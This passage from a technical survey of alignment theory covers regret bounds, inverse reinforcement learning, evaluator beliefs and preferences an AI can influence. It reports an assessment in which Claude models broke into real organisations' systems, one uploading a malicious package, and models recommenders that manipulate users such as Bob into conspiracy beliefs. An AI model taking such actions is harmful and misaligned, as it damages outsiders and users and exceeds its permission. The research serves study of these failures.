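| 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.325 | 1 |

In the third row, the learned reward overstates how much better the right answer is. The policy therefore gives users more right answers than the penalised optimum would, but its KL-regularised regret is positive because it has moved too far from the starting model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses a mixed measure that still compares the policy with the penalised optimum but leaves out the penalty. By that measure, this policy's regret is −0.117.

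Temperature-zero regret depends only on which answer ranks first, so it is much easier to reduce than KL-regularised regret. Wu and colleagues study a learner that updates its reward after each human comparison of two responses, and prove that its total KL-regularised regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\log T$. Kang proves that, for a similar learner, total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

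The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers. The set of candidates must also be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the others as closely as desired. Under every candidate, for almost every prompt, one response must beat all others by at least some fixed margin. A candidate's regret is then either zero or above a fixed minimum. Any candidate with positive regret also predicts people's comparisons noticeably worse than the true reward does. The probability that such a candidate still fits the data best falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the sum of these probabilities is finite.

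The difference is just as large when learning from a fixed set of comparisons. Ignoring constants, cutting the guaranteed regret from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 100 times as many comparisons for the KL-regularised measure and about twice as many for Kang's measure. In a simulation with six possible responses, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before the hundredth round.

The margin is a demanding condition for language because two paraphrases of the best answer may be equally good, leaving no single best response. Kang argues that the condition suits cases where people can tell the best response from the others, but a theorist would have to group paraphrases together to make it hold. In practice, a model that samples its answers, as in the second row of the table, still gives the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, and nobody can search every possible text for the one that the learned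 reward ranks highest.

### Where errors in the reward model enter

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses from the starting model, searches a small part of that space. Hsu and colleagues bound the regret of a family of methods that reweight the starting model's responses in this way, with best-of-N as an extreme case:

$$\text{regret} \le \text{sampling error} - \text{gain} + \sqrt{C-1}\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{RM}} + \lVert \hat r \rVert\bigr) + \sqrt{1+D}\;\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$$

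- The sampling error comes from drawing a finite number of responses.
- The gain is how much the method raises the average learned reward.
- $\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the learned reward on the starting model's responses, and $\lVert \hat r \rVert$ is the typical size of the learned reward on them.
- $C$ measures coverage. It is the average, over the best policy's responses, of how many times likelier that policy makes them than the starting model does.
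- $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the method moves from the starting model.

The error therefore appears in two terms, multiplied by poor coverage in one and by distance in the other. Suppose $\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.05 and the method always returns a response that the starting model gives one time in 100. Then $1 + D$ is 100, and the last term is $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. The whole error may be on that response, since an error of 0.5 there adds $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$ to the mean squared error, which equals $0.05^2$.

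The bound is more useful for locating the sources of regret than for certifying a model. In the example with a right and a wrong answer, a method that always picks the right one has no regret, but the formula still gives $0.707 - 0.5 \approx 0.21$ even with a perfect reward model and unlimited samples.

A better selection rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, there are a true reward and a reward model with typical error $\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$ for which the method's regret is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon_{\text{RM}}$ relative to some policy with coverage at most $C$. This holds when $C$ is at least 16 and within the range the starting model allows. For $C = 100$ and an error of 0.05, this lower bound is 0.125.

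Hsu and colleagues tested selection methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 responses per question. As $N$ grew, best-of-N at first gave more correct answers, but then its accuracy typically fell while the learned reward kept rising. A more cautious method from Huang and colleagues avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Hsu and colleagues' method adjusts its level of caution for each prompt based on how the highest learned rewards are spread. It reached higher accuracy than Huang and colleagues' method and also avoided the decline.

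### Learning to choose when the reward is unknown

These bounds take a reward model and its error as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead study when labelled examples are enough for a learner to choose good responses. In their setup, a response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The learner knows a class $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions that includes the true one. It trains on $m$ prompts, each with $k$ responses from the starting model and a label for every response. It then sees a new prompt with $k$ new responses and must pick a good one.

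The class is *alignment learnable* if some learning algorithm succeeds for every choice of three numbers between 0 and 1, namely $\gamma$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. With a large enough finite $k$, and then a large enough finite $m$, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{the chosen response is good}] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data. The same $k$ and $m$ must work for every true reward in the class, every distribution of prompts, and every starting model that gives a good response to almost every prompt with probability at least $\gamma$. Since rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of a bad choice is essentially the regret averaged over prompts. The standard is therefore more lenient than ε-value alignment, which would limit the regret on each prompt.

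Whether a class of reward functions is learnable depends on its *alignment dimension*. The class *shatters* a set of $d$ pairs of responses, each pair answering some prompt, if for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function in the class gives 1 to the chosen responses and 0 to the others. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some set of $d$ pairs, or infinity if there is no largest.

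The smallest shattered example has one prompt, two responses and two opposite rewards. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a report, and the responses are a single sentence and a full page.

| Reward function | Single sentence | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| $r_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $r_1$ | 0 | 1 |

Either response could be the good one, so the class shatters the pair and has dimension 1. One labelled response is enough to determine which function is true. With 100 reports, the dimension is still 1 if the reader wants either sentences in every report or pages in every report, but it would be 100 if the reader's taste could differ independently from report to report.

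Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. When it is finite, the learner trains a comparator to distinguish good responses from bad ones, then uses it to run a tournament among the $k$ candidates. If two of five are good and the comparator makes no mistakes on mixed pairs, each good response beats all three bad ones. A bad response can beat at most the other two bad ones, so the winner must be good. When the dimension is infinite, a new prompt can always involve pairs that the training data gives no information about, and the learner has to guess.

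The theorem also implies that a learner can choose well without knowing the whole reward function. Suppose the single sentence is always acceptable, while the full page is acceptable for some reports and not others, with no pattern. No finite sample determines the whole reward function, but the alignment dimension is 0. The learner can pick the sentence whenever it is among the candidates, without any training. A learner that first fits a reward function to the data may do worse, because it may wrongly judge the page acceptable for a new report and choose it.

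So far the result covers only rewards that rate a response as good or bad, and it requires a class of reward functions that is sure to contain the true one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the more common case in which people only say which of two responses they prefer. The class is probably the harder requirement for a developer to meet, since someone has to know enough about what people want to rule out most reward functions.

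### Assessing a model without a reward function

All of these papers assume $r^{\star}$ without addressing whether such a function exists, and their experiments need a stand-in for it. Hsu and colleagues use answer keys as the stand-in for mathematics questions and a second reward model for open-ended requests. A developer judging a deployed model has no such function for most of what the model does.

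*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told each model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. It would be easy to reward a model for retrieving the secret, but that reward would give no weight to the outsiders whose systems the model entered on the way.

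Anthropic instead looked for two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic considered whether each model took signs of a real environment seriously, cared about effects on real people and checked that it had permission. It also looked for evidence that the models hid their actions or pursued goals beyond the task, but found none. Anthropic calls its ratings of the transcripts "subjective".

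The evidence came from reading the models' written reasoning, questioning them, examining their internal activity and replaying the incidents with changes. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence piece by piece, they classified 79 per cent of it as real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the target about 69 per cent of the time, and about 23 per cent when a notice forbidding access was added.

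These criteria concern a model's reasons, which regret does not measure. The replays come closer to the formal definition because they estimate what a policy tends to do rather than what it did once. In the original run, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. To calculate regret from such frequencies, someone would have to assign numerical values to the harm of a break-in and the benefit of a finished exercise.

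They would also need to know how often such situations arise. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the testing program is designed to provoke bad behaviour. It says that building tests that represent a model's ordinary use is an open research problem. Without such tests, a developer could not estimate a deployed model's average regret even if they knew the true reward function.

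## Can a human's true reward be learned from behaviour?

A developer has to know the true reward function to calculate regret, and most of the evidence about that function comes from what people do. Suppose for now that the function exists and never changes. It can still be impossible to learn from behaviour. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including any that give every state the same reward. Theorists call a reward function *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to determine it.

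### Different rewards, same behaviour

Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, produces a whole family of reward functions that fit equally well. Over a whole trajectory, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

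Suppose a robot watches someone who sweeps a dirty floor and leaves a clean one alone. As in the vacuum example, the true reward is 1 for each step that begins with a clean floor, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 10 for a clean floor and 9 for a dirty one.

| Floor and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, wait | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, tip dirt out | 1 | −0.9 |
| Dirty, sweep | 0 | 0 |
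| Dirty, wait | 0 | −0.9 |

The shaped reward amounts to a penalty of 0.9 for each wrong move. Someone who wanted only to avoid the penalties would sweep exactly as often as someone who wanted a clean floor.

Economists met the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, which infers people's preferences from the choices they make over time. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the two fields now use closely related mathematics. Both often assume that a person chooses actions at random but favours better ones, with probabilities that grow exponentially with an action's value. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a policy $\pi$ of this kind. Without the paper's time indices, it is

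$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s')\right]$$

Any choice of the numbers $\nu(s)$ gives exactly one reward function under which $\pi$ is optimal and $\nu(s)$ is the value of state $s$. Setting them all to zero leaves $R = \log\pi$. If a person sweeps a dirty floor 80 per cent of the time and waits the other 20 per cent, sweeping gets a reward of −0.22 and waiting gets −1.61. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits the behaviour perfectly, although it only records the person's habits on a logarithmic scale.

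Recent theory has made this limit more general without removing it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from small tables of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation that picks one reward from each family of equivalent rewards. This gives statisticians a definite reward to estimate, but it need not be the person's actual reward. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, no estimator can distinguish two rewards that generate identically distributed data.

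### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the kind of data used to learn it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows how much remains undetermined for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
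|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ in every starting state, and rewards for transitions nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
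| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour because the frequency of mistakes shows how much a person cares. At the gate with the three-step detour, the human with weights of −1 and −5 gains 3 by going round the flower bed instead of through it. If she chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ is the action's value, she goes round 95 per cent of the time. With weights of −1 and −3, she would gain only 1 and go round 73 per cent of the time. If she never made mistakes, she would always go round in both cases.

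Comparisons between outcomes can also leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose a person always ranks outcome A above B and B above C. This ranking alone doesn't determine whether a robot should choose B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, it should choose B, but if they are worth 1, 0.1 and 0, it should toss the coin. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between lotteries of this kind would determine the reward except for its scale, shaping and its values on unreachable transitions. Noisy comparisons also reveal how much better one outcome is than another, but only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

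### When the environment changes

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot acts in the same environment it learned in. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that all the rewards that fit a noisily rational person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order in that environment. The rewards that fit an optimal person's behaviour have the same optimal policies but may rank the others differently, which matters if the robot can't find an optimal policy.

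The learned fines can make the robot act badly in another house. Suppose the robot that learned the fines in the first table moves to a house where its brush is worn and only smears the dirt, but a caretaker cleans any dirty floor the robot leaves alone. The robot should wait, but it has learned a fine of 0.9 for waiting on a dirty floor and none for sweeping, so it smears dirt forever. Its regret from a dirty floor is 9, the maximum possible, compared with zero in the old house.

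The robot would have done better to attach the fines to outcomes, losing 0.9 whenever a step ended with a dirty floor. Potential shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. But rewards for outcomes introduce another ambiguity. Suppose a cart on a ramp slides left or right with equal probability, and the human doesn't care which. A learned reward of 1,000 for left and −1,000 for right has the correct average of zero, so it fits the human's behaviour. If the ramp wears and the cart slides right 51 per cent of the time, the average falls to −20, and the robot will go to great lengths to avoid the ramp. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, the average learned reward in the new environment can take any value.

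A change in the discount factor can be just as harmful. If the learned reward contains shaping for a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ and the robot plans with $\gamma_2$, the additions no longer cancel. They leave

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_2^{\,t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

Let $\Phi$ be −1,000 in a store cupboard and 0 elsewhere. If $\gamma_1$ is 0.9 and $\gamma_2$ is 0.91, the robot in effect gets an extra reward of 10 for each step it spends in the cupboard.

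A robot can therefore learn from unlimited, flawless data, be exactly aligned in the environment that produced the data, and still have large regret in the next environment, as the delivery robot did when the detour grew longer. These theorems describe which rewards are consistent with the data. A learning algorithm biased towards small or simple rewards might never select one that gives 1,000 for sliding left, but that bias comes from its designer, not from the data.

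One remedy is to observe people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. Economists often instead assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called an *anchor action*. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are 4,000 unknown rewards, but behaviour supplies only 3,000 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. An anchor in each state removes 1,000 unknowns. If an assumed anchor value is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people would do in new conditions.

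Some uses don't require the exact reward. Researchers used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. New trips use much the same roads as old ones, so the ambiguity about the reward probably does little harm here.

### Preferences or mistakes?

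So far, the learner has known how the person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which converts any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair that satisfies

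$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can satisfy this, since the planner might produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward. The next table gives four explanations for why a woman walks around the flower bed at the gate where the detour takes three steps. Her true weights are −1 and −5.

| Planner | Weights (path, flowers) | What a robot maximising this reward does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best route | −1, −5 | Goes round | 0 |
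| Always picks the worst route | 1, 5 | Cuts through | 3 |
| Goes round whatever the reward | 0, 0 | Either | 0 or 3 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | None, but 1 for doing whatever she does | Goes round | 0 |

In the second row, she loves trampling flowers and is so bad at planning that she never manages it. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as if its sign were reversed. Then

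$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A perfect planner with reward $R$ therefore acts exactly like a perfectly bad planner with reward $-R$. Watching her at more gates doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same choice at every gate. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which data from several environments can reduce. If the robot can't rule out any reward function, for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

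Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity could identify the true pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function is a simple operation, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The explanations in the last two rows are almost as simple as the policy, because a short program can build them from it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish it from the true pair.

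They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, having people think of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so knowing someone's policy doesn't settle how to divide it into wishes and errors. The claim that the true explanation is more complex is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that gives the true pair the shortest description. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity can't single out the true pair.

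One possible solution is to assume that human planning, including its biases, was close to optimal in the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

### Assumptions about human error

They argue that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these. People often agree about what someone else wants, for example that the woman at the gate is not trying to trample the flowers, so they must share some of these assumptions.

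Even a weak assumption, that people choose the best action more often than any other, excludes the planner that always picks the worst route. Skalse and Abate examined how wrong such assumptions can be before the inference fails. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, the exponential rule used above for the woman at the gate. Even if the person's errors don't follow that rule, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward with the right optimal policies in the original environment, as long as the person takes each action at least occasionally and the optimal ones most often. If the woman goes round only 60 per cent of the time, the learner underestimates how much she cares about the flowers, but it still sends the robot round.

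The condition fails when a person's usual choice is a mistake. Suppose she is often in a hurry and cuts through 70 per cent of the time, although she later wishes she hadn't. The learner estimates that cutting through is better by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so the robot drives through the flowers, with a regret of 3. More data would make this estimate more certain but would not correct it.

Requiring the learner to rank all policies correctly is stricter. The Boltzmann model then tolerates an error only in the parameter that sets how noisy the person is, and a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error at all. All the standard models are also sensitive to mistakes about the person's discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities. However small the mistake, for some true rewards the learned reward can be nearly 0.5 away on a version of the STARC distance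 that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the two functions are close to unrelated. Such mistakes are likely, since most IRL algorithms assume that people discount at a constant rate, and much behavioural research suggests that they don't.

These are worst cases. In the cupboard example, a discount factor that was wrong by 0.01 did harm only because $\Phi$ was enormous. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the human led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. More accurate models of people should therefore help in practice, even though no realistic model will be exactly right.

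Researchers who measure biases usually hold something else fixed, such as the reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. One test drew 215 random settings of three attention biases, simulated 80 trajectories for each, and reliably recovered the biases. The paper assumes that the reward is known and leaves inferring rewards and biases together to future work. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players, which inferred the players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that they wanted to win the game. That assumption is safe in tennis, but a robot trying to learn what someone wants can't assume that it already knows.

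*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead assumes that a person may be careful about some features and careless about others. Someone who demonstrates a delivery while thinking about speed may ignore the flowers but still care about them. The robot asks the person for more demonstrations, this time paying attention to the neglected features, and treats these as reliable evidence about those features only. The method assumes that people pay attention to what the robot asks about, and its reliability settings were chosen using simulated human feedback.

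### When the human misjudges the machine

People can also be wrong about what a machine has done. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the learner accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand grasped the ball, it can infer that grasping is good.

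They assume that the human cares about certain features and gives each a fixed weight. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in a trajectory $\xi$, and let $\varepsilon(o)$ list how strongly the human believes each is present after observing $o$. With weights $w$,

$$\text{true return} = \lambda(\xi)\cdot w, \qquad \text{human's score} = \varepsilon(o)\cdot w$$

A learner that knows $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ can solve for $w$ from the scores. Two sets of weights fit the same scores if their difference contributes nothing to any score. The ambiguity is the set of changes these differences make to the true returns. It disappears if the true feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of the belief lists.

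In one example, a storyteller wants to learn what a child called Alice likes. Alice scores four stories, which are described by their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

| Features Alice sees | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | −3 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 0, 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth stories together give a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict her opinion of any story with these features.

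The same arithmetic shows how a mistaken belief can mislead a learner. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who judges computer code by its vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the true weight of a vulnerability is −5 and that of validity is 1. The evaluator sees four blocks of code. One is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so it scores 1. The other three have no vulnerabilities and reveal the remaining weights. Adding a fifth block, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, changes what a learner can infer:

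| Learner | Weight of a vulnerability, four blocks | With a fifth block |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the evaluator notices everything | 0 | −2.5 |
| Knows what the evaluator believes | Unknown | −5 |

With four blocks, the first learner wrongly infers that vulnerabilities do no harm. The second correctly treats the scores as no evidence about vulnerabilities, although a poorly designed algorithm might still give them a positive weight and so reward them. After the fifth block, which scores −4, the first learner has scores of 1 and −4 for blocks it treats as having the same features, and a least-squares fit predicts a score between them. The second learner infers the right weight even though the evaluator is still wrong about one block.

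This depends on knowing what the evaluator believes, and nobody has a complete list of the features a real person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore require only a belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and human scores that the true model allows. If a covering model has no ambiguity, the learner can use it in place of the true model and still recover the right returns. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but have not yet tested this. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but its ambiguity is always at least as large as the true model's, so it may need more feedback on cases that the evaluator understands.

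## What happens to the definition when human preferences change?

Even a learner that knows exactly what a person believes still estimates a single set of weights. The definition of ε-value alignment measures both values with a single reward function $R$, and $\theta$ stays fixed throughout a CIRL game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences differ from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins.

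A robot that wrongly assumes fixed preferences is slow to notice a change. Suppose the workshop owner walks round the sawdust ten times because she wants to keep it, then changes her mind and starts sweeping it up. With the probabilities used earlier, each walk round the pile multiplies the robot's odds that she wants to keep it by 4, and each sweep divides them by 4. She has to sweep ten times before the robot's probability that she wants to keep it is back to 50 per cent. A robot that gave recent evidence more weight would adapt faster, but would also be more likely to mistake a careless moment for a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that data from the same people over time can show whether and how their preferences change.

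Keeping up with changing preferences is easier than deciding which ones a machine should serve when it can also influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this harder problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might also learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, which would leave her satisfied with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

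### A reward function that the machine can change

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP):

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle$$

As before, $S$ contains the world states and $A$ the machine's actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a condition the person might be in, including their beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgements, and $R_\theta$ is their reward function in that condition. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is new. It gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next $\theta$, so the machine's action $a$ can change what the person wants. The process runs for $H$ steps, called the *horizon*, without discounting.

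A DR-MDP is for cases where a person would score the same event in the same circumstances differently at different times. Some changes in what a person asks for don't require one. If someone wants breakfast at eight but not at nine because she has eaten by then, a fixed reward function that depends on whether she has eaten can describe her preferences.

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$ over all $H$ steps, including steps at which the person has a different $\theta$. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$, meaning every $\theta$ that some policy could bring about.

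Changing preferences don't always make the definition ambiguous. In the garden example, suppose the delivery robot's owner starts with weights of −1 for path steps and −5 for flowers, and living with the robot could change her flower weight to −3. At the gate with the three-step detour, going round is best under both sets of weights, so the robot can ignore the change. At the gate with the five-step detour, going round is better under her original weights (−5 against −6), but cutting through is better under the later ones (−4 against −5), so no route is optimal under both.

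### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook at the next step. His two reward functions disagree about both actions:

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
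| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Altered | −100 | 100 |

The AI should never show him conspiracy theories if it is judged by his original reward function, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but should always show them if it is judged by his altered one. Over ten steps, doing nothing has zero regret under the original function and a regret of 2,000 under the altered one, while showing him conspiracy theories every time has a regret of 1,100 under the original function and zero under the altered one. Mixing the two actions doesn't help much, since every policy has a regret of at least about 710 under one function or the other. Brown and colleagues' definition measures how well a policy does under either function, but doesn't specify which function to use.

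One option is to let Bob judge each step by the outlook he has at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. Bob then scores the first exposure at −100 and every later one at +100. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning approximately maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's outlook at that moment.

| Horizon | Total if the AI does nothing | Total if it shows conspiracy theories every time |
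|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

A score of −100 may be too mild if Bob dreads this outcome. If he gave the first exposure −1,000 instead, influence would raise the total score only at horizons of 13 steps or more, and he could lower the score further as the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues argue that the altered Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

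### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward function evolve differently from that baseline. The AI needn't intend the change, so side effects count too.

They prove that long horizons create such incentives under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers finite problems with two reward functions, no randomness, and a change that the person can't reverse. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the average real-time reward per step that some policy earns in the long run after the change, and $\bar r_{\text{never}}$ the best long-run average without it. If

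$$\bar r_{\text{after}} > \bar r_{\text{never}}$$

then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change. The reason is that the cost of bringing the change about is paid once, while the gain grows with every further step. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is the same. Influencing him costs 110 at the first step compared with doing nothing and gains 90 at each later step.

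This suggests giving machines short horizons, and sometimes that works. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a form of manipulation that takes twenty, and it has no reason to give up reward now for more later. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click at once and erodes the user's trust afterwards, so a recommender with a short horizon serves it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted. Carroll and colleagues construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

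It can also be hard to tell how short a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how much longer the user will keep watching in that session. It looks only one choice ahead, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend later. If engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy that a long-horizon planner would find.

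### Eight candidate objectives

Since no choice of horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that specify whose judgement counts. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the reward for step $t$ under $R_\theta$, $\theta_t$ is the person's condition at that step, and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that they would have been in condition $\theta$ by then if the AI had done nothing. Each objective applies to expected values.

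| Objective | What the policy maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changing the person can't change the standard | Locks in early views and can still favour influence |
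| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta p_t(\theta)\, r_\theta(t)$ | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on helping people improve on those changes, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, with preferences evolving as they would without the AI | Forbids influence outright | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Later gains from influence don't count | Allows influence that pays at once, and limits ability |
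| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^{*}}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^{*}$ | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | No sum: a Pareto-efficient policy that no reachable $R_\theta$ ranks below inaction | No version of the person should lose by the AI's existence | Often permits only inaction |

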